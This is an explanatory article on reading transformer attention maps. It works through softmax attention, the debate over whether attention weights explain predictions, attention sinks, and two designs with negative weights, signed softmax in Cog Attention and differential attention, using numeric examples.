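# Negative attention weights and the reading of attention maps

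## What does a reader take an attention map to show?

An attention map is a table of numbers that a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models, computes while it processes a text. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each row of the table belongs to one token and lists the weights that all the tokens, including that one, carried when the model updated it. Researchers usually draw the table as a heat map and look for the dark cells. If the row for a pronoun is dark in the column of a noun, a reader may take this to mean that the model has linked the two.

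In the standard design, every entry in an attention map lies between 0 and 1. Some newer designs allow negative entries, so the way people read standard maps does not automatically apply to them. That way of reading relies on simple arithmetic.

### One row, worked out

A transformer represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information from one token to another. Each head produces its own attention map. BERT-base, an early and much-studied transformer from Google, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 maps for one text.

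A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of the reading token (the one whose row it is) and the key of another token settle how heavily the first draws on the second. The value holds the material that moves. The head takes the dot product of query and key, which is the query-key score, and divides it by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each vector, to keep the scores in a manageable range. Softmax then raises *e* to each score and divides by the total for the row. For reading token *i* and token *j*:

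$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here a_ij is the attention weight shown in one cell of the map, and o_i is the weighted sum of value vectors that the head computes for token *i*.

This example uses the row for *bank* in the attention map of the three tokens *the river bank*. The vectors have four entries, so the divisor is 2, and the query of *bank* has dot products of 1, 5 and 3 with the three keys.

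| Token read | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.090 |
| river | 5 | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.665 |
| bank | 3 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.245 |

If the value vectors (shortened here to two entries) are (1, 0) for *the*, (0, 1) for *river* and (1, 1) for *bank*, the weighted sum is (0.335, 0.910). Most of it comes from *river*, as one would expect from the map.

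An attention map shows only part of what a head does. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the choice of which tokens to read from is completely separable from what the head reads there and writes elsewhere. Queries and keys determine the choice. What the head reads and writes depends on the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, whose product, the output-value (OV) matrix, is a fixed linear map that the head applies to every token. If x_j is the vector of token *j*, the head adds a_ij · W_O W_V x_j to the reading token *i*, but the attention map shows only the weight a_ij.

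So a token's contribution, which is what it adds to a head's output or to a prediction, can differ greatly from its weight. If *river* had a value vector a hundred times shorter, its weight would still be 0.665, but its contribution would be negligible. The OV matrix can also reverse a vector, which is how some softmax heads suppress a token that has a positive weight in the map. And because all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same running total, one head can cancel what another adds.

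### Three properties of a softmax row

A softmax attention map looks readable for good reasons. No weight is negative, because an exponential is always positive, and each row sums to one, because the formula divides by the row's total. A weight near zero also means that the head hardly used the token. The token's value vector is multiplied by almost zero before it is added to the sum, and deleting the token from the row would barely change the other weights.

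These properties make a row look like a fixed total divided among tokens, and researchers have built methods on that reading. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, called attention naturally interpretable because a weight has a clear meaning: "how much a particular word will be weighted" in computing the next representation of the current word. Where BERT had split a word into several tokens, they summed the weights going to those tokens and averaged the weights coming from them, so that each word's weights would still sum to one. They also measured how widely each head spread its attention by computing the entropy of its rows, which presupposes that a row is a probability distribution.

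The arithmetic of attention does not show that a large weight means a large influence on the model's prediction, which is the inference readers most often want to draw. Researchers have argued over it since 2019.

### Do the weights explain the prediction?

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. They used BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should give different predictions. Neither expectation held up well. On movie reviews, the ranking of words by attention had an average correlation of 0.37 with a ranking by gradients (how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word), where 1 means identical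 order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.3 with a ranking by the effect of leaving each word out. On newsgroup posts, the gradient correlation fell to around 0.1.

In their second test, Jain and Wallace looked at a negative review for which the trained model put much of its attention on the word *waste*. They constructed another set of weights that favoured quite different words, including *was*, and the prediction stayed the same to two decimal places.

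When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the gradient correlation on movie reviews rose to about 0.65, a result not reflected in the title. A plausible reason is that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words before attention is applied, so the weight on one position no longer applies to a single word. The same concern applies to every transformer layer after the first.

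Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the constructed weights are weaker evidence than they seem. Jain and Wallace had altered the weights directly, one text at a time, independently of the parameters that compute them, and no one had shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions while making their attention weights as different as possible from the original ones. They found such models, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had constructed.

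They then used each set of weights to guide a much simpler network that processes each word in isolation. On movie reviews, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights and 0.700 with the adversarial weights. On one of the four datasets, hospital records of anemia patients, the adversarial weights did as well as the original ones. On the whole, though, the original weights carried information about the words that the others lacked.

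That refutes the idea that attention weights are arbitrary, but not the earlier paper's finding of weak correlations, which Wiegreffe and Pinter said they found convincing. They argued that whether attention provides an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one. A plausible explanation makes sense to a human reader. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) gives a causal test for a faithful one, in which removing the components that the explanation identifies as important should degrade performance in proportion.

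By that stricter standard, the evidence today is mixed and depends a good deal on which heads are read. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, studied modern transformers, including versions of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5. They blocked random subsets of the earlier tokens, recorded how the probability of the model's response changed, and fitted one coefficient per head so that the combined attention weights would predict the change. For Phi-3.5, the common practice of averaging the weights over all heads gave quite poor predictions. With the fitted coefficients, the same weights did about as well as methods that repeat the blocking experiment dozens of times for every new text. The maps therefore do contain information about which tokens affect the response, but a reader cannot tell which maps contain it until someone has intervened on the model.

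### Special tokens and attention sinks

Dark cells in an attention map regularly mislead readers when they fall on special tokens, which the input format adds to the tokens of the text. BERT's input starts with [CLS] and has a [SEP] at the end of each passage, and many later models put a beginning-of-sequence token, [BOS], in front. These tokens stand for no word, but they receive a very large share of the attention.

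Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long, and found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to [SEP]. An even spread would have given each [SEP] token less than one per cent. They considered whether [SEP] gathers a summary of the passage for other heads to use, but doubted it because more than 90% of the attention from [SEP] went to [SEP] tokens, leaving little for the rest of the passage.

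The evidence better fits a different explanation, that a head attends to [SEP] when its function does not apply to a word. In one head of layer 8, the objects of verbs attend to their verbs, while words that are not nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. Gradients also support this, since from layer 5 onwards changing the attention to [SEP] hardly changed the model's output. More than half of the attention shown in those maps therefore has very little effect on the output.

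The general term for a token that receives high attention but carries little content is attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines sinks by this mismatch, so high attention alone is not enough. In Llama and other widely used language models, the sink is usually the first token, which by one count takes the largest weight in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that the weights in a row have to sum to one even when no token in it is relevant. Sinks may carry more content than the definition implies, as *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that they hold global information about the input.

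Sinks preserve the three properties. The weights on [SEP] are positive and count toward the total of one, and the tokens left with little weight are in fact little used. Readers have adjusted to sinks by discounting them. Clark and colleagues, for example, skipped [SEP] and [CLS] when they looked for the word a head attends to most. Negative weights require a bigger adjustment because they change the arithmetic.

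### What the negative-weight designs give up

Designers long regarded non-negative attention weights as an advantage. *cosFormer* (2022) named non-negativity as one of two key properties of softmax, after an experiment in which a function that sets negative values to zero outperformed two that kept them. It conjectured that a model does better when it ignores whatever correlates negatively with the reading token. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives reason to doubt this as a general rule, since it reports that transformers still train effectively when the map has negative entries and rows that do not sum exactly to one.

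Softmax can give a token almost no weight, but it cannot subtract the token. If the scaled score of *river* in the example were −2.5 instead of 2.5, its weight would drop from 0.665 to 0.013. Signed softmax, used in a design called Cog Attention, applies softmax to the absolute values of the scores and then restores each sign, so the row becomes 0.090, −0.665 and 0.245. Weights can now be negative, and their sum, −0.330 here, varies from row to row. The absolute values still add up to one, and a weight near zero still marks a token that the head hardly used.

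Differential attention, the mechanism of *Differential Transformer* (2024), computes two softmax maps and subtracts the second, scaled by a learned factor λ, from the first. Here too, the weights can be negative. Each row sums to 1 − λ instead of 1. *Differential Backpack Language Models* (2026) divides by 1 − λ in its analysis to restore a sum of 1, but the results are still not shares in the ordinary sense, because they can include values such as 1.5 and −0.5.

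In differential attention, a weight near zero also doesn't necessarily mean that the head ignored the token, as a reader used to softmax would assume. Suppose the first map gives three tokens the weights 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the second gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and λ is 0.8. The resulting row is 0, 0.42 and −0.22. None of the first token's value vector reaches the output, but both maps gave the token a great deal of weight, and the two amounts cancelled after the second was multiplied by λ. The token still affects the other weights, because deleting it while keeping the other scores fixed would change them from 0.42 and −0.22 to 0.67 and −0.47.

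## How does signed softmax give a token a negative weight?

*More Expressive Attention with Negative Weights* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2024) introduced signed softmax as the core of Cog Attention. Signed softmax changes only the rule that a standard attention head uses to turn a row of scores into a row of weights. The head computes queries, keys, values and scaled dot products as before.

### From scores to signed weights

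The head applies softmax to the absolute scores and then restores each sign, as in the row for *bank*. If s_ij is the scaled score between reading token *i* and token *j*, the weight is

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{sign}(s_{ij})\,\frac{\exp(|s_{ij}| - m_i)}{\sum_l \exp(|s_{il}| - m_i)}, \qquad m_i = \max_l |s_{il}|$$

The term m_i is the largest absolute score in the row. It cancels out of the fraction and only keeps the numbers small enough for a computer to represent.

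If a row of four tokens has the scores 2, −3, 0.5 and 1, then m_i is 3 and the four exponentials add up to 1.585.

| Token | Score | Absolute score minus 3 | Exponential | Signed softmax weight | Ordinary softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 1.000 | −0.63 | 0.004 |
| C | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.082 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| D | 1 | −2 | 0.135 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

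Token B has almost no weight under softmax, but under signed softmax it has the largest absolute weight in the row, and the head subtracts its value vector. Token A's weight falls from 0.63 to 0.23, although its score is the same, because B now makes up 63% of the total absolute weight. Tokens with positive scores keep their proportions to one another, so A's weight is 2.7 times D's under both rules.

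The row sum is −0.26, so if all four tokens had the same value vector *v*, this head would return −0.26*v*, whereas a softmax head would return *v*. The head also multiplies any component that the value vectors share by the row sum, which here shrinks and reverses that component.

Signed softmax gives the same weights as softmax when every score in a row is positive. When every score is negative, all its weights are negative, and the largest in magnitude goes to the token with the lowest score, to which softmax would give the smallest weight.

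### Why the formula keeps an exponential and an absolute sum

A simpler rule would divide each score by the sum of the absolute scores. For the same row, this gives similar weights of 0.31, −0.46, 0.08 and 0.15. But under this rule, a head can't concentrate on one token by scaling up all its scores. If all four scores double, these weights don't change, whereas under signed softmax the weight of B goes from −0.63 to −0.86. In a text of a thousand tokens, a head using the simpler rule would spread much of its weight over tokens that hardly matter.

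Subtracting the maximum is a standard precaution, because exponentials quickly grow too large to store. Ordinary softmax code subtracts the largest score, but signed softmax must subtract the largest absolute score. If a row contains the scores 2 and −100, subtracting 2 from the absolute values leaves an exponent of 98, and *e* to the power of 98 is about 3.6 × 10^42, more than an ordinary 32-bit number can hold. Subtracting 100 leaves exponents of −98 and 0, so neither exponential is too large.

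A model that writes from left to right must not read later tokens. Standard code blocks them by setting their scores to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Taking the absolute value would turn minus infinity into plus infinity and give the blocked tokens all the weight in the row. Code for signed softmax therefore has to block later tokens after taking the absolute values.

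The choice of denominator matters most. One could restore the signs before dividing, then divide by the signed total so that the row still sums to one. In the example, the signed exponentials (without the subtraction) are 7.39, −20.09, 1.65 and 2.72, and their total is −8.33. Dividing by it gives weights of −0.89, 2.41, −0.20 and −0.33, which sum to one, but each has the opposite sign from its score. In a row with only the scores 2 and −2, the total would be zero and the weights undefined. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids both problems because that sum is always positive. It also keeps the output vector no longer than the longest value vector in the row.

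### The jump at zero

Under signed softmax, a token's weight jumps when its score crosses zero, whereas under softmax it changes smoothly. If token C's score were 0.001 instead of 0.5, its signed softmax weight would be 0.032, and at −0.001 it would be −0.032. Softmax would give it 0.090 in both cases. The jump is larger in rows where no score is far from zero. With four scores all close to zero, each weight is about 0.25 or about −0.25, depending on the sign of its score. A score of exactly zero gets a weight of zero, because the sign function in PyTorch, the software library Lv and colleagues used, returns 0 for it, but computed scores are rarely exactly zero.

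A softmax head can discard a token by giving it a very low score, but in signed softmax a very low score produces a large negative weight. The weight is smallest in magnitude when the score is zero. Even there, the token's exponential is 1, so its weight is negligible only if other tokens in the row have large absolute scores. The tokens a head hardly uses therefore tend to have scores near the break at zero, where the sign flips. A small change in the input or in numerical precision can turn a faint positive cell of the map into a faint negative one, so only the signs of large weights are robust to such changes.

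Training also gets no signal about the jump, because a network learns from slopes and the slope of the sign function is zero everywhere except at the jump itself. The slope of a token's weight *a* with respect to its own score is |a|(1 − |a|), which doesn't indicate that the weight will change sign when the score crosses zero.

Signed softmax weights also depend on where the scores lie relative to zero, whereas softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding the same number to every score in a row therefore leaves softmax weights unchanged but can change signed softmax weights. Adding 4 to the scores in the example makes them 6, 1, 4.5 and 5. Signed softmax then gives 0.63, 0.004, 0.14 and 0.23, exactly the same weights as softmax, and B no longer has a large negative weight. A model with signed softmax has to learn where its scores lie relative to zero as well as how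 they compare with one another.

### The earlier case for non-negative weights

When Lv and colleagues proposed the rule, there was already published evidence against it. *cosFormer* had tested negative similarities in a version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) trained on Wikipedia articles, and the results led to the view that non-negativity was essential. The validation loss, a measure of prediction error, was 2.343 with negative similarities left in, 2.246 with negative entries in the queries and keys shrunk, 1.993 with those entries set to zero, and 1.915 with softmax. Accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose in the same order from 58% to 79%.

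These differences are large, but it is doubtful that negative weights caused them. The general formula in *cosFormer* divides each row by the plain sum of its similarities, which can approach zero or turn negative when the similarities have both signs. Signed softmax avoids this problem by using an absolute denominator. The variants with negative weights also lacked the exponential. The remaining gap between 1.993 and 1.915 suggests that the exponential itself helps, and *cosFormer* credited softmax with concentrating the weights and stabilising training. The experiment is therefore evidence against one way of allowing negative weights, but it provides little evidence about signed softmax.

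*Self-Adjust Softmax* later showed that transformers train well with negative entries, but this also supports signed softmax less than it may seem to. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each softmax weight by its score, so the row in the example becomes 1.25, −0.01, 0.07 and 0.23. Token B's weight is negative but tiny, because softmax had already reduced it to almost zero. Signed softmax gives token B the largest weight in the row by magnitude, so it needed separate tests.

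### What the sign is supposed to add

Lv and colleagues expected negative weights to make a single head more flexible. In a softmax head, the fixed OV matrix determines whether the head copies or deletes a token. In Cog Attention, the sign of the query-key score can determine this instead, and that score depends on the text. One head can then add one token and subtract another in the same row, while the OV matrix refines the information taken from them. To illustrate this, they examined heads that identify names in a sentence.

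*Differential Backpack Language Models* disputes that signed softmax adds much to a standard transformer, where the value and output matrices already contain negative numbers and can carry out a subtraction later. Both positions are reasonable, because one concerns a single head and the other a whole model. A single softmax head cannot add a given token vector in one context and subtract the same vector in another, but a softmax model can do so by using two heads with opposite OV matrices and attending with the one that gives the right sign. Signed softmax might therefore reduce the number of heads required without letting the whole model do anything new.

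The other expected benefit is a reduction in representational collapse, the tendency of token vectors in deep layers to become alike. A softmax head always outputs an average of value vectors, and repeated averaging makes vectors more alike. A head with negative weights can also subtract value vectors, so its output need not be an average. In *Integral Transformer*, Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025) trained a Cog model and a softmax model and compared a related quantity, the rank of their attention maps (roughly, how many rows are not combinations of other rows). In the third layer from the end, the Cog model had the higher rank for every text, but in the last layer it did for only 58% of texts, not far above the 50% expected if the designs did not differ.

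Their own design did better on this measure, at 69% in the last layer, without using negative weights. It averages several sets of scores and then applies one ordinary softmax. Negative weights may help against collapse, but on this evidence this design works better.

### Training and the choice of layers

When Lv and colleagues used signed softmax in every layer, the model converged more slowly than the softmax model, with a higher loss after a given number of training steps. They therefore kept softmax in the first and last layers. In a Cog model built this way, the attention maps for those layers have ordinary softmax rows.

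Lv and colleagues found that the signed softmax weights in the last layer were all positive or all negative, which makes them equivalent to ordinary attention. If a head's scores are always positive, signed softmax equals softmax. If they are always negative, the weights equal −1 times the softmax of the negated scores, and a softmax head can produce exactly the same output with its key and output matrices negated. Signed softmax adds something only if a head's signs vary, within a row or between rows.

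The first layer is harder to explain. *ZeroS* (2026), which describes another design with negative weights, also treats the first layer as an exception. Its method removes from softmax the part that gives every token an equal share, so each row sums to zero and any component that all the value vectors share disappears from the output. *ZeroS* keeps the equal share in the first layer to preserve that component. Signed softmax does not remove the shared component altogether, but it can shrink or reverse it, as the row sum of −0.26 showed, so a similar explanation is plausible.

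The results from Kobyzev and colleagues suggest that lower layers do better with standard attention whether or not the replacement allows negative weights, and that negative weights are therefore not the whole explanation. Signed softmax did slightly better when they used it only in the top half of the layers, with softmax below, than when they used it in every layer. Their own design, whose weights are strictly positive, also did better in the top half. In one comparison it averaged 40.6% on a set of benchmarks when used in the top half and 39.0% in the bottom half, compared with 39.8% for plain softmax.

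Kobyzev and colleagues report that Cog Attention converged about as fast as standard attention, whereas the original experiments found slower convergence. They attribute their result to the method adding no trainable parameters and little computation. That would explain equal time per training step, but the slowdown in the original experiments was in progress per step, and an operation that takes little computation can still make learning harder. Most of Kobyzev and colleagues' comparisons also used signed softmax in only half of the layers, where any slowdown would probably be smaller.

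### Accuracy

Lv and colleagues trained a 141-million-parameter Cog model that averaged 44.35% on language benchmarks, compared with 42.98% for a softmax model of the same size. They reported that Cog Attention also did better at 600 million and 1 billion parameters. All of these models are small by the standards of current language models.

An outside test by Kobyzev and colleagues found a smaller advantage. They trained 125-million-parameter models on 28 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and stories, then tested them on eight benchmarks without worked examples. The average score was 39.8% with softmax, 40.3% with signed softmax in the top half of the layers, and 40.1% with signed softmax in all layers.

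The individual scores make even that half-point look uncertain. On ARC-Easy, which has school science questions, the top-half Cog model scored 41.3% against softmax's 44.3%. Its largest gain was on BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions, where it scored 60.4% against 57.1%, but always answering yes would score about 62%. It also gained on MMLU, with 26.4% against 24.9%, where guessing among the four options yields 25%. The comparison gives one score per model and task, with no measure of how much scores would vary if training were repeated.

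Kobyzev and colleagues left out Cog Attention when they moved on to models with 1.2 billion parameters, because they thought differential attention and their own design were more promising. They had also found that about half of the Cog model's weights on [BOS] were negative, and they doubted that a model should subtract a token that other models rely on so heavily.

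## How does subtracting attention maps produce negative weights?

Differential attention produces negative weights by subtracting one ordinary softmax map from another. Every entry in both maps is positive, but a token's final weight is negative when the head subtracts more than the token's weight in the first map. The sign therefore depends on how the two maps compare, whereas in signed softmax it depends on whether a single score is above or below zero.

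### The two maps and λ

In *Differential Transformer*, each head has two sets of query and key matrices, and computes a separate softmax map from each. It has only one set of values, which both maps use. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices, the head's output is

$$O = \left(\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_1K_1^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) - \lambda\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_2K_2^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\right)V$$

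The part in the large brackets is the attention map. To keep the number of parameters the same as in a standard transformer, the design uses half as many heads and makes each value vector twice as long. The paper's 3-billion-parameter model has 12 heads per layer, compared with 24 in a standard transformer of the same size. The subtraction is meant to work like noise-cancelling headphones. The idea is that both maps give irrelevant tokens similar weights, so subtracting one map from the other mostly cancels those weights.

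All heads in a layer share one λ, which the model learns through a roundabout formula:

$$\lambda = \exp(\lambda_{q1}\cdot\lambda_{k1}) - \exp(\lambda_{q2}\cdot\lambda_{k2}) + \lambda_{\text{init}}$$

The four vectors on the right are learned, and λ_init is a constant. The purpose of the exponentials is to make λ learn at a pace that matches the rest of the network. When both dot products are zero, the exponentials cancel and λ equals λ_init. That constant depends on the layer number *l*:

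$$\lambda_{\text{init}} = 0.8 - 0.6\,\exp(-0.3\,(l-1))$$

It is 0.2 in layer 1, 0.36 in layer 2, 0.62 in layer 5 and 0.76 in layer 10, and approaches 0.8 in deeper layers. The exact schedule has little effect on validation loss. In 1.4-billion-parameter models, the loss was 3.062 with this schedule, 3.065 with a constant 0.8 and 3.066 with a constant 0.5.

### One row, worked out

Suppose a row has four tokens and λ is 0.8.

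| Token | First map | Second map | 0.8 × second map | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | −0.06 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Token A gets a negative weight although it has the largest entry in both maps. A weight is negative exactly when the token's entry in the second map exceeds its entry in the first map divided by λ. A's entry in the second map is 0.70, which exceeds 0.50 / 0.8 = 0.625.

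Tokens C and D have the same entries in both maps, and they keep a fifth of their weight. The subtraction multiplies what the maps have in common by 1 − λ, so it doesn't fully remove it.

The condition is much harder to meet when λ is small. In layer 1, λ starts at 0.2, so the entry in the second map has to be more than five times the entry in the first, and no weight can fall below −0.2. When λ is 0.8, any ratio above 1.25 is enough. Before training changes λ, negative weights are therefore easier to produce in deep layers than in early ones.

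One can also state the condition in terms of scores. Let s₁ and s₂ be a token's scaled scores in the two maps, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the totals by which the two softmaxes divide. The token's weight is negative when

$$s_2 - s_1 > \ln\frac{Z_2}{Z_1} + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The right-hand side is a threshold that depends on the whole row and is the same for every token in it. The sign of a token's weight depends on whether the gap between its two scores is above or below this threshold. As the gap crosses the threshold, the weight passes smoothly through zero, without the jump that signed softmax has. Adding the same number to every score in one map doesn't change the weights, because the gap and the threshold shift by the same amount.

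### What the normalisation discards

Before the output matrix combines the heads, *Differential Transformer* divides each head's output vector by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared entries). It then multiplies the result by the constant 1 − λ_init, which keeps the gradients about as large as in a standard transformer.

This normalisation removes the head's overall scale. If every weight in the worked row were five times as large, the weights would be −0.30, 1.10, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 1, and the head would pass on the same vector. The row sum of 0.20 therefore has no effect of its own. The ratios between the weights matter, and so does the overall sign, because normalising a vector does not reverse its direction. A weight of −0.06 can be a small correction in one row and the largest entry by magnitude in another. The divisor also depends on all the tokens,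 so removing one from the sum rescales the contributions of the others.

The original design needs this normalisation. Without it, the validation loss of the 1.4-billion-parameter model rose from 3.062 to 3.122, worse than the standard transformer's 3.087. The paper attributes the increase to unstable training, since the outputs of differential heads vary more in size from head to head. Adding the same normalisation to a standard transformer hardly changed its loss, so normalisation alone does not account for the original design's lower loss.

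With the normalisation in place, a differential model with 6.8 billion parameters performs as well as a standard one with 11 billion, according to the paper's fitted curves. *Differential Backpack Language Models* reports almost no difference in a much smaller test, with a single run of each model at 70 million parameters. The differential transformer had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 21.00, and the standard one had 21.09.

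### Which rows can a head produce?

For λ between 0 and 1, *Differential Backpack Language Models* proves exactly which rows are possible. If b_j is the weight of token *j*, the row must satisfy two conditions:

$$\sum_j b_j = 1-\lambda, \qquad \sum_j \max(-b_j,\,0) \le \lambda$$

If p is a row of the first map and q is the corresponding row of the second, subtraction gives the weights b = p − λq. Since p and q each sum to 1, the weights in b sum to 1 − λ. Since p_j is never negative, b_j can be at most λq_j below zero. These limits add up to λ over the row, so the negative weights total at most λ in absolute value.

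Every row that meets both conditions is also within reach, as a short construction shows. For each token with a negative weight, set q_j to −b_j/λ, and set the other entries of q to zero. These entries total at most one. Put whatever is missing on any token, then let p = b + λq. The result has no negative entries and sums to one, so it is a valid row for the first map. (Softmax never gives exactly zero, so a head can only come arbitrarily close to rows that require zeros.)

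Applied to the worked row, the construction gives A an entry of 0.075 in the second map. If the remaining 0.925 goes to D, the two maps are:

- first map: 0, 0.22, 0.03, 0.75
- second map: 0.075, 0, 0, 0.925

Subtracting 0.8 times the second map from the first gives −0.06, 0.22, 0.03 and 0.01, the same row as in the table. But nearly all the weight in these maps is on D, while most of the weight in the original maps was on A. A reader who has only the signed map therefore cannot work out how much weight either softmax gave a token.

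The second condition is stricter than a limit on each entry. For example, when λ is 0.8, the row 1, 0.8, −0.8, −0.8 has the right sum of 0.2, and every entry is within the required range of −0.8 to 1. But no pair of softmax maps can produce this row, because its negative entries total 1.6 in magnitude and the limit is 0.8.

The two conditions also cap the negative mass, the share of a row's total absolute weight that lies on negative entries. This share reaches its maximum of λ/(1 + λ) when the negative weights sum to −λ and the positive ones to 1. The cap is 17% for a λ of 0.2 and 44% for 0.8, and it stays below half for any λ under 1. In the worked row, the negative mass is 19%. Signed softmax has no such cap, since all the weights in a row can be negative. The two designs differ even in the simplest row, which belongs to the first token in a model that generates text from left to right.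 This token can attend only to itself, so both softmax maps give it a 1 and its weight is 1 − λ, while signed softmax would give it either 1 or −1.

If two tokens have values *u* and *v*, a softmax head can only reach points between them. Within the limits above, a differential head can go past *u*, to a point such as 1.5*u* − 0.5*v*, once its weights are rescaled to sum to one. Reaching that point requires a λ of at least one third. The starting value of λ is too low in layer 1 and just high enough in layer 2. At λ = 0.8, the head can get as far as 5*u* − 4*v*.

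### When λ exceeds 1

The original formula allows λ to exceed 1. If λ were 1.2 in the worked example, the row would be −0.34, 0.18, −0.03 and −0.01, which sums to −0.20. Tokens C and D would have negative weights even though each has the same weight in both maps. A token can even have a negative weight when its weight in the second map is smaller than in the first. For example, if λ is 2, entries of 0.40 in the first map and 0.25 in the second give 0.40 − 2 × 0.25 = −0.10.

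The positive weights still cannot total more than 1, so the negative ones total between λ − 1 and λ in absolute value. Dividing such a row by its sum to restore a total of 1 reverses every sign, because the sum is negative. The row above becomes 1.70, −0.90, 0.15 and 0.05.

A little algebra shows what such a head is doing:

$$p - \lambda q = -\lambda\left(q - \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\,p\right)$$

A head with a λ of 1.25 produces the same output as a head with its two maps swapped and a λ of 0.8, except that the output is reversed and 1.25 times as long. In the original design, the normalisation removes the extra length and the output matrix can undo the reversal. A λ above 1 therefore doesn't let the head compute anything new, but the same computation appears in the map with every sign reversed.

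λ has exceeded 1 in two trained models. One is the differential Backpack, a language model that stores several fixed vectors, called senses, for each word and predicts from a weighted sum of them. With four senses per word, λ averaged 1.03 and reached 2.15 for a single sense. Forcing λ to stay below 1 raised the perplexity from 33.30 to 33.62. With 16 senses, the same restriction made no measurable difference. The model does not normalise the sum, so the scale of the weights matters, which may be why the restriction raised perplexity in the four-sense model.

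The other case is the network in *Learning to Solve Compositional Geometry Routing Problems* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which uses differential attention to plan tours over points, lines and areas. Each of its eight heads has its own λ, which started at 0.5. After training, λ had risen to 1.04 in one head and dropped to between 0.22 and 0.48 in the other seven. The rows of the first head's attention map sum to about −0.04, so it adds and subtracts almost equal amounts. Neither case comes from a large language model.

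### Version 2

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Transformer V2*, rule out a λ above 1 by design. The four Microsoft researchers, who had also worked on the original, no longer learn one λ per layer. Each head computes a λ for every reading token from that token's vector x_i:

$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sigmoid}(x_i\cdot w), \qquad o_i = \sum_j \left(p_{ij} - \lambda_i\, q_{ij}\right) v_j$$

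Here w is a learned vector, p_ij and q_ij are the entries of the two softmax maps, and the sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Row i sums to 1 − λ_i, which is always positive but now varies across rows and heads. The two conditions on reachable rows still apply, with a different λ for each row.

The second change makes the two maps share their keys as well as their values, so they differ only in their queries. Many current models already share keys and values across a group of query heads to save memory. Version 2 pairs heads within such a group and subtracts one from the other. When Ye and colleagues paired heads from different groups instead, training became visibly unstable and the loss was higher.

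The code computes an output for each softmax map and subtracts the outputs. This is equivalent to applying a single signed map only because both softmax maps multiply the same values. If the values differed, each token would have two weights, each on a different vector. The code never builds the signed map, so anyone who wants to look at it has to compute both softmax maps and subtract one from the other.

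The condition for a negative weight is simpler when both maps use the same keys. The gap between a token's two scores is then the dot product of its key with the difference between the two queries, divided by √d. In any one row, the tokens with negative weights are those whose keys lie beyond a certain point along the direction of that difference.

Version 2 also drops the normalisation of each head's output. Ye and colleagues report that this normalisation led to very large gradients and numerical instability in large training runs because it could greatly magnify a head's output. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with unrelated values, its output shrinks to about 1/90 of the size of a single value vector, and the normalisation scales it back up about 90-fold. The original design needed the normalisation mainly because it used double-length values and a single λ for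 all tokens, and version 2 uses neither.

Without this normalization, the scale of a row matters again. In version 1, the row −0.06, 0.22, 0.03, 0.01 has the same effect as a row with weights five times as large, but in version 2 it adds a vector a fifth as long as that row would. A head can also output almost nothing by making its two maps alike and its λ close to 1. A softmax head can't do this if the values are unrelated, and Ye and colleagues consider this ability particularly important for stable training and for eliminating attention sinks.

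They also tested two other ways of setting λ. Fixing it at 1, so that the head subtracts one map from the other, made the outputs too small at the start of training and raised the loss. Removing the sigmoid, so that λ could take any value, also raised the loss and made training less stable. This is some evidence that large language models do not benefit from a λ above 1, though without the sigmoid λ can also be negative or very large.

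One objection, which signed softmax also faces, is that a standard transformer could in theory learn the same subtraction by giving two heads opposite output matrices. Ye and colleagues answer that training would have to make two sets of parameters exact negatives of each other, which they assume it rarely does. Building the subtraction in also saves about a quarter of the attention parameters. In support, they report that a standard transformer with one and a half times as many heads had a higher training loss than version 2, which has the same number of parameters.

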